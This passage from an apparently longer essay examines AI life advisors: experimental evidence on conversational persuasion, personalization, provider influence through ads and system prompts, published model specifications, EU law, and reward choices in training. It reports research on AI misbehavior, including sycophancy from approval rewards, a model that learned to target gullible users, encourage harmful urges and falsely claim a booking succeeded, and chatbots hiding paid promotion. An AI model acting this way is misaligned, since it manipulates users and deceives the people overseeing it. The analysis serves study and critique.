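An appeal can be acceptable even if it stirs emotion. "Your daughter's recital starts at seven" may move the user more than any message about birthdays, and it is a fact she needs. The birthday message is a problem because the advisor searched her record for something that hurts. If she had written the birthday message herself on Sunday and asked to see it on Tuesday, it would pass more of the tests. The advisor could then send it, labeled as hers and with an end date.

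## Limiting persuasion and the provider's influence

The five messages at 5:45 all served a goal the woman had set for herself. Her advisor's provider has its own goals, such as selling subscriptions or advertising, and it can give the advisor instructions she never sees. The harm the provider could do depends partly on how well an AI can persuade people in conversation and how much having a record of the person helps it do so.

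### How far a conversation moves people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

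Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In one study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

They also compared what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
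| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A provider can therefore make an advisor much more persuasive with an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to.

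Models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. When the newer version was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Making up information didn't seem to help, since one model told to do so became less accurate but no more persuasive.

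Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of people who initially disagreed by 26.5. In those settings, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. This complicates a designer's choice, because plain information did well in the comparison of reminders. The woman can weigh one relevant fact, but she can't check 22 claims about careers, six or seven of them wrong.

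### What personal data adds

The gain of 0.4 points from personal information is surprisingly small. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. All three used people's initial opinions and their explanations of those opinions, and two also used details such as age and party. No method added more than a point in any study.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without them. Odds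 of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812} = 0.644.$$

This is the source of the widely quoted finding that, excluding ties, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time.

But the figure combines the effect of GPT-4 itself with the effect of the six facts. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 48.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 percent). By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60 percent of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be from 49 to 69 percent.

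The two studies are therefore compatible. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one or from none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough conversations to detect a small benefit, and found one. The format may also matter, because GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debates. It couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have counted for more.

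Pooled results from earlier research are inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though results varied widely. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from the debates described above.

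Clumsy personalization can make an AI assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve an expert-recommended budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It was most persuasive when it kept a neutral tone and ignored the person's background. Explaining the arguments in terms of someone's job or hobbies made it less persuasive, as did adding praise and emojis, but doing both worked about as well as doing neither. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it. An AI may therefore be able to persuade people to reject expert advice without knowing anything about them, at least when the experts can't respond.

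Errors in a profile also make it less useful to a persuader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written donation appeals, found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic ones. Accurately tailored messages raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies. In the debates in *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model was less persuasive with personalization alone than with a simple prompt, but it was most persuasive when it combined personalization with fabricated statistics.

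Training seems to affect a model's persuasiveness more than tailoring its text to the reader does. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations.

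All this is weak evidence about a life advisor, however. In personal decisions, facts about the user are often reasons for or against a choice, so a persuader could gain much more from knowing them. A missed birthday dinner has a lot to do with whether the woman should take a job with longer hours, whereas a voter's age has little to do with whether a city needs a flood barrier. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a method that could help test this. In one part of the study, participants supplied a real decision of their own, which a model turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Researchers could compare conversations about such statements with and without a memory profile to see what the profile adds.

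An AI advisor may gain influence through frequent use, even without a profile of the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a survey-based profile of each person for another, and had neither for a third. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalization did, though personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Users would therefore still grow attached to an advisor if its provider deleted their profiles.

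### Signals the user doesn't mean to send

In addition to a profile of a user's past, an AI advisor can use data from a watch or headset to track how the user is reacting now. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. A chatbot then argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

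Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all conversations, their opinions moved toward the chatbot's position 53 percent of the time when it had the readings and 26 percent when it didn't. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without the readings.

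The study is small, and it can't separate the effect of the readings from the effect of the instructions that came with them. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants found the adaptive chatbot hardly more persuasive than the ordinary one, but they may just have been tired, since disclosure always came halfway through. Disclosure did not clearly make their opinions harder to change. Until there is better evidence, a life advisor has no good reason to use such signals during a conversation about a decision. If the woman wants her watch to alert her when she is too tired to decide, it can do so without sending her pulse to a system that tries to persuade her.

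### How the provider's values reach the user

A provider can influence users without trying to persuade them. It chooses the text for *pretraining*, the initial training in which a model learns what people tend to write and think. In post-training, people or other models compare sample replies, and the provider selects these judges and writes their guidelines. The provider also writes a specification of how the model should behave and a *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

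The resulting model has recognizable moral tendencies. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' verdicts and reasons on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas with those of Reddit users. The models agreed with people when people agreed with each other. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of verdicts calling the behavior acceptable differed by about 34 percentage points between GPT models and humans. The models often gave the same verdict every time, even though people split almost evenly.

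The models' reasons were narrower too. Their ten most cited values made up 81.6 percent of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2 percent for the humans' top ten. Autonomy made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of the humans'. The comparison is a little unfair, since it compares many commenters with a few models, and a single commenter may also care about only a few things. But one model advises millions of people, so its narrow range of values affects more people than any commenter's does. The woman's advisor will probably treat the promotion as a question of her autonomy and well-being, which both matter, but a varied group of friends would raise other values as well.

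Prompting can reduce this narrowness. When Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of the values that people typically raise in similar dilemmas, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3 percent and the variety of values increased by 13.1 percent. Prompting a model this way brings its answers closer to those of Reddit users, which is also a value choice.

Experiments with writing assistants provide some evidence that a model's slant can change its users' views. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Participants given an assistant whose suggestions favored one side argued for that side more often, and their own opinions in a survey afterward were closer to it. In later experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias didn't reduce its influence.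 The researchers chose the slant, so these experiments don't show how strongly a real assistant's defaults affect anyone. But the woman may well ask her advisor to draft an email accepting the job. If the draft includes a sentence about how she has always wanted to lead a team, and she leaves it in, she may come to believe it.

The system prompt is the easiest of these channels to change. A provider can edit it overnight without retraining the model.

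### Advice and advertising in one conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of a change in instructions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterward, they asked the readers whether the system had favored any books, and if so, which. The last column gives the share of the books readers named that were sponsored, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

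| How readers found the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

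If people had chosen at random, 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so nearly all the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. Labels helped people notice the promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be chance. There were no significant differences between the five models used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

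Readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it. In the groups that faced active promotion, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points after readers learned which books were sponsored, so most who had wanted the book still wanted it. This is a problem for any test that relies on users' later approval, because people can be content with a choice that a sponsor paid to influence.

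A book is a minor purchase, and many readers would have enjoyed several of the options equally. The woman would be harder to steer on whether to accept the promotion. But once she has accepted it and asks which management course to take, she is in much the same position as those readers.

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT, the largest assistant, in early 2026. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in August, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, that the system chooses ads based on the current conversation and does not use past chats or memories.

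That limit is valuable, but a single conversation can reveal a great deal. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several turns and runs an auction for the ad space. Information from memory could also leak into the conversation. If the advisor mentions the woman's late evenings because they are in her profile, that detail becomes part of the current conversation, and an ad system that read the advisor's replies would receive it without opening the profile.

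In September, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as conversations with a business's agent that open when someone clicks an ad. This moves the sales talk out of ChatGPT's own replies. But someone who has just discussed her career with one helpful chatbot may not be much more guarded with the next, particularly in the same app.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such agents wouldn't need a psychological profile to be effective. AI-written ads matched to people's personalities did about as well as human-written ones. AI-written ads that used general tactics, such as appeals to authority or popularity, beat human-written ads 59.1 percent of the time.

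### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly set out how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the model should help users "make their own best decisions" without "steering users with an agenda." The model should still question assumptions and give critical feedback. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the rules forbid steering users through selective emphasis or omission, and a business that builds on the model may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

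OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to never intentionally using system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products. The company also intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on ranked rules. It asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign. It favors independent thinking and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, a standard close to reflective agency. It also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people, except for harms to the company that Claude's own conduct might cause.

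The two approaches suit different problems. Outsiders can check a rule against selective omission by looking for what a reply left out. A disclosure principle covers cases that no one wrote a rule for, such as the birthday message, but only if the model recognizes them.

Both companies rank their own instructions first, those of businesses that build on the model second, and the user's third. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this ranking in Anthropic's case. The ranking settles conflicts between instructions. It doesn't mean that the user's interests matter least, but it does affect advice. If the woman's employer provides a career assistant that runs on one of these models, the employer could limit it to jobs within the firm. Under either document, the employer shouldn't be able to have the assistant pose as impartial while talking her out of leaving.

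The promises have gaps. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes features such as memory. A system that sends "puts career first" to the model and omits "evenings are for family" could slant the advice even if the model followed every rule. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the document, and Anthropic has some specialized models that its constitution doesn't fully fit. Either company can rewrite its document. In the book experiment, models from both companies promoted sponsored products when told to, and were able to hide that they were doing so.

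### Safeguards and their weak points

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The provider can publish its specification and system prompts, and the advisor can tell the user which values shaped a reply. But Anthropic's constitution is more than 20,000 words long, and few people will read it before asking for advice about a job. More of them would see a short note in the conversation, though the results with "Sponsored" labels suggest that it might not change what they do. Disclosure probably does more good by letting journalists, researchers and regulators check whether the provider does what it promised.

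Separating advice from sales removes the sales influence rather than just disclosing it. In the book experiment, a sponsored position in a list had little effect, while the chatbot's words had a large one, which suggests that the separation should cover what the advisor says. The advisor should therefore have no information about which products are sponsored, and the ad system should have no access to the user's profile or to replies based on it. A stricter provider would also keep ads out of conversations about work, health, money and relationships.

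Commercial pressure can still get around this barrier. Longer conversations leave room for more ads, so a provider could profit from a chattier advisor even if the advisor never recommends a product. OpenAI's commitment about time on the site addresses this problem, but OpenAI decides what time counts as beneficial. Subscriptions don't remove the pressure, because a provider that depends on them benefits when users feel unable to cancel.

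Outside auditors could test whether the barrier holds by giving the advisor a set of invented users, asking each question with and without a sponsor, and comparing the replies. Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random, so quality couldn't explain why people picked them, and an auditor could do the same. They point out that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Tests with invented users may miss what happens to a person with two years of history, and an audit of today's model is weak evidence about next month's update. An auditor who depends on the provider for fees or access also has a reason to be lenient.

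Being able to leave gives users some protection. If the woman can take her profile to another advisor, her provider has more to lose by betraying her. European data protection law already gives people a right to receive the data they have provided in a form that other services can read, but regulators' guidance doesn't extend this right to what a company has inferred about them. That may be for the best, because a recorded guess is easily mistaken for a fact. Portability also makes it easier for a scammer or a controlling partner to obtain the whole record at once. And switching helps only if the advisors differ, which is doubtful given the narrow range of values Russo and colleagues found in ten models.

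Law could go further and impose a duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies entrusted with people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company can't be loyal to users while its business depends on selling access to their attention. Their objection is strongest against social networks that depend on advertising. A company that charges for its advisor and can keep ads out of the advice could honor such a duty more easily.

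A court would still have to decide what loyalty to the woman means when her own wishes conflict. It could ask whether the provider profited from the advice, hid that from her, or used what she had confided against her, but it shouldn't rule on whether she ought to have taken the job. Even this narrow duty could lead a cautious provider to give only bland advice, for fear of being sued over anything more definite.

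### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether distorting people's behavior is the system's objective or only its effect. A separate clause bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

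These thresholds are high. If an advisor used the woman's guilt to sell her a 300-euro course, a regulator might struggle to show significant harm. Her weakness for praise and her tiredness late at night aren't among the listed vulnerabilities, though the general ban could still apply. The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices may protect her better, because it covers misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

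The Digital Services Act limits how online platforms use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behavior. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, and may not show minors any ads based on profiling. They must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

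Legislators wrote these rules for search engines and for services that spread content to the public, so it is less clear how far they apply to private conversations. A chatbot that searches the web works partly like a search engine, but giving advice about a marriage is not much like returning search results. It is also debatable whether choosing an ad based on one conversation involves profiling, though it probably does if the system infers from that conversation that the user is depressed.

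A designer can adopt the principle without waiting for a court, for example by adding a button that shows the woman the reply she would have received without her profile. This would give her something like the non-profiling option.

### If no advisor can be neutral

A provider could object that these safeguards aim for an impossible ideal. Every advisor has to emphasize something, as O'Neill and colleagues argued and Lang partly accepted, so a provider may as well choose the emphasis openly and let people who dislike it use another product.

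The premise is right, but it doesn't make every influence equally acceptable. A doctor's advice also reflects values, and patients can still object if a drug company pays the doctor to prescribe its drug. The advisor's emphasis on autonomy might be a mistake, but it is a consideration the woman can accept or reject. A sponsor's payment has no bearing on which course is best for her, so she would want to discount any part of the advice that the payment influenced.

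An auditor can test for bias without a neutral advisor as a standard of comparison. The auditor can swap the names of the provider's product and a rival's, then check whether the recommendation follows the name. The same method works for values. The auditor can present one woman who wants to decline a promotion and another who wants to accept it, with equally good reasons, and check whether the advisor asks both for the same amount of justification.

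Swapping details like this can't detect a consideration the advisor never raises with anyone. An advisor might treat both women fairly and tell neither that a manager who schedules the whole team's calls at six is causing part of the problem. To find such omissions, the auditor has to compare the advisor's reasons with those of many different people, including some who think the provider's values are wrong.

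## Choosing what to reward in training

When an auditor finds a slant in a released advisor's replies, it often comes from what the provider chose to reward in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a common stage of post-training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would judge a reply.

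Clicks, return visits and thumbs-up ratings are the easiest judgments to collect because users already produce them. If the woman taps thumbs-up under an answer about her promotion, she records how she felt a few seconds after reading it. She won't know for months whether the advice was good for her, and by then the provider may have trained two more models on ratings like hers. A return visit could mean that the last answer helped her, or that it left her less able to decide without asking. An advisor trained on these signals learns to please the impulsive part of the user that Kleinberg and colleagues described.

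### What rewarding approval did to two chatbots

Meta trained a model to write replies likely to earn a heart emoji, which users could attach to messages in its Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions that gave hearts no weight, a little weight or more weight. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

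Users leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand. The middle version raised that rate by 9.7 percent, but its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. The most heavily weighted version raised the rate by 28 percent, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Both became more cheerful and asked about half as many questions at the end of a reply, counting stock offers like "How can I help you further?" The most heavily weighted version also kept saying goodbye for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which overlap with a life advisor's work.

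If people had put heart reactions on replies that took their side in a quarrel, training would have reinforced taking their side just as readily. That would have been harder to notice than a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, because it would have looked like kindness.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened its primary reward signal.

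In a trial before the release, some users preferred one candidate version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the good trial results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it couldn't reveal what was wrong with the reward.

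OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by clicks or time spent, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Returning is weak evidence of benefit. A study of emotional use of ChatGPT, published by OpenAI, found that extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, though unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to count visits. The Decoder reports that it aimed to raise daily active users by 5 percent by the end of 2025.

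### What users approve of

The largest study of how such approval relates to users' judgment is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

An advisor could do any of these to the woman by convincing her that every department head works late, pressing her into judging that missed dinners don't matter, or writing an acceptance email that she sends without meaning what it says. The definition concerns outcomes and leaves out most losses of ability. If she let the advisor decide everything and the results suited her values, she wouldn't count as disempowered, though her reflective agency would probably have shrunk.

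The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. For instance, a user who keeps asking for moral verdicts creates the potential for the AI's values to replace her own. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 daily.

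Rates were much higher for personal subjects, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 5 percent on health and less than 1 percent on software. The AI put beliefs at risk mainly by endorsing what users already thought, and seldom by inventing anything. In the conversations about values, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. Where actions were at risk, it often wrote complete messages for people to send.

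The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they showed signs, often stated regret, of having acted against their values.

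They also tested a *preference model*, Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on comparisons between replies. This one favored helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and the preference model was used to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among the picks barely changed as the sets grew. This reward was better than raw thumbs-up data, but it did little to discourage disempowering replies.

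These findings don't establish how many people were harmed. Signs of actual disempowerment appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions, but someone who regrets sending an email may never return to say so. The researchers saw single transcripts and couldn't follow anyone over time. The user ratings covered whole conversations, came only from people who chose to rate, and don't show what the same people would have thought of a different reply. The automatic ratings are also rough, since more than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

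Flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers make no claim about the cause, because users may have changed too. They also note that people may like to defer. Their approval would then be sincere, but still a poor guide for training an advisor meant to strengthen their judgment.

### Raising the score by changing the user

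All these signals share a formal problem. A system that earns its score from a person's reactions can improve its replies, or it can change the person so that she reacts better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* works this out with a model in which the person's state of mind, $c_t$, can change at every step $t$. Her state determines the score $R_{c_t}(a_t)$ that she gives to the system's action $a_t$. If each action counts by her reaction at the time, the system maximizes

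$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{c_t}(a_t),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it takes into account.

The paper's example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A step without a conspiracy theory scores zero. Over three steps, converting Bob earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$ and leaves him satisfied, while leaving him alone earns nothing, so the highest-scoring strategy is to convert him.

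An advisor could do the same to the woman more gently, by soothing her guilt until she stops caring about her evenings and has nothing to complain about. Helping her leave work at six is harder and sometimes annoys her.

Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't reliably help. For a simple setting with one irreversible change of mind, the paper proves that a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person gives a higher average score than the original ever could. Looking only one step ahead rules out slow efforts to change the user, but it encourages clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, could therefore discourage quick flattery but increase the reward for influencing users slowly.

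Picking a different version of the user as the judge doesn't help much either. The paper compares eight objectives, and each one either allows undesirable influence or can leave the system doing almost nothing. Four of them matter most for an advisor.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system changes her into someone easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Only the person it has produced gets to judge it |
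| The user's at the start | It holds her to old views, even if she outgrows them |
| Every self she could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as none | Often only doing nothing passes |

Rewarding an advisor for satisfying the user's initial preferences can still change the user for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

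These results describe ideal strategies in toy problems. They show which strategies a reward encourages, but a real training run may never find them.

### Models that learned whom to exploit

Later in 2024, an experiment showed that a model could learn such strategies quickly in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users confided an urge, such as to use drugs, and approved if the chatbot supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these urges. In another setting, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking system had returned an error.

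Most real people wouldn't reward such replies, so the researchers made only some of the confiding users susceptible. The susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly. The result didn't depend on telling the model that anyone was gullible, and a memory profile full of late-night doubts would offer many other cues.

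Mixing standard safety data into the training set, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before. A provider that tests its advisor only on typical users could therefore miss the problem.

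The researchers wrote the simulated users and decided what would please them, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product. It was a warning about a practice that providers were beginning to adopt, and OpenAI's update followed about five months later. In that episode the model became more flattering in general, which isn't evidence of targeting. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that real people approve of some conversations that put their judgment at risk.

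### Asking users what they want to see

One alternative is to reward what people say they want instead of how they react. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tried this with data from its survey of 806 Twitter users. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it. They then built a new feed for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. These feeds contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's engagement-based feed.

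But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Users saw less hostility toward their own party and about as much toward the other. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other party avoided most of this side effect. The researchers chose from a very small pool, half of it selected for engagement, so a platform with more civil posts from the other side might do better. They also looked only at what the feed would contain, not at the effects of using it for months.

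An advisor trained this way could easily develop the same fault. If asked what kind of advice she wants, the woman might sincerely say she'd like less about the birthday dinner. The system would then learn to leave out the consideration she finds hardest to face, and its replies would seem calmer and more respectful as a result. Her stated preferences are a good guide to tone and length, but they are less reliable for deciding which reasons she should hear.

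### Asking again after three weeks

*Delayed endorsement* is a user's judgment, made days or weeks later, of whether advice was good for her. Suppose a provider is choosing between two replies to people with job offers. Reply A congratulates them and helps them accept. Reply B suggests that they first find out what the job would do to their evenings. The figures are invented:

| | Approve now | Endorse after three weeks |
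|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 80% | 40% |
| Reply B | 60% | 65% |

If delayed endorsement has weight $w$ and immediate approval has the rest, the scores are

$$A = 80(1-w) + 40w = 80 - 40w, \qquad B = 60(1-w) + 65w = 60 + 5w.$$

Reply B scores higher when $45w > 20$, so delayed endorsement needs more than 44 percent of the weight. A provider that gave it only 20 or 30 percent would still train its advisor to give reply A. The data can't determine the right weight, so someone at the provider has to choose it.

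Missing answers make the problem worse. Suppose everyone who endorses the advice answers the later survey, but only a third of the others do, because disappointed people have stopped using the advisor. Reply A's endorsement rate then appears to be 67 percent instead of 40, and reply B's 85 instead of 65. Reply B now needs about 52 percent of the weight to win.

The signal is also hard to learn from. Over three weeks, the woman may have had 20 conversations and a quarrel with her boss, so we can't tell from her later verdict which reply made the difference. Han and colleagues could predict hearts well, but they caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research on rewards that include long-term outcomes, but doesn't test one.

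### How an advisor can manufacture endorsement

With delayed endorsement, the user judges the advice after the advisor has had three weeks to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes judging by the final self as "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier objections no longer count.

Suppose training leads the advisor to follow reply A with weekly messages about how well the new job suits the user, and this raises endorsement of reply A from 40 to 70 percent. Reply A now scores higher than reply B both immediately and after three weeks, so no weighting of the two scores would favor reply B. The users' evenings are the same as before, and nobody at the provider planned for the advisor to send these messages.

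Some users would endorse bad advice without any follow-up. *Who's in Charge?* found that most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to express them, while those who had sent messages the AI wrote for them often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me." A survey after three weeks would probably detect the woman's regret about sending the email, but it would miss her mistaken belief that every department head works late, because she would still hold it.

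Attachment can also produce lasting approval. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users protested, partly because they found its successor cold, as Fortune (2026) reported. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could be about 100,000 people. Some of them may have been right that it helped them, but their loyalty alone can't show that it did, because people might also be loyal to a model that made them dependent.

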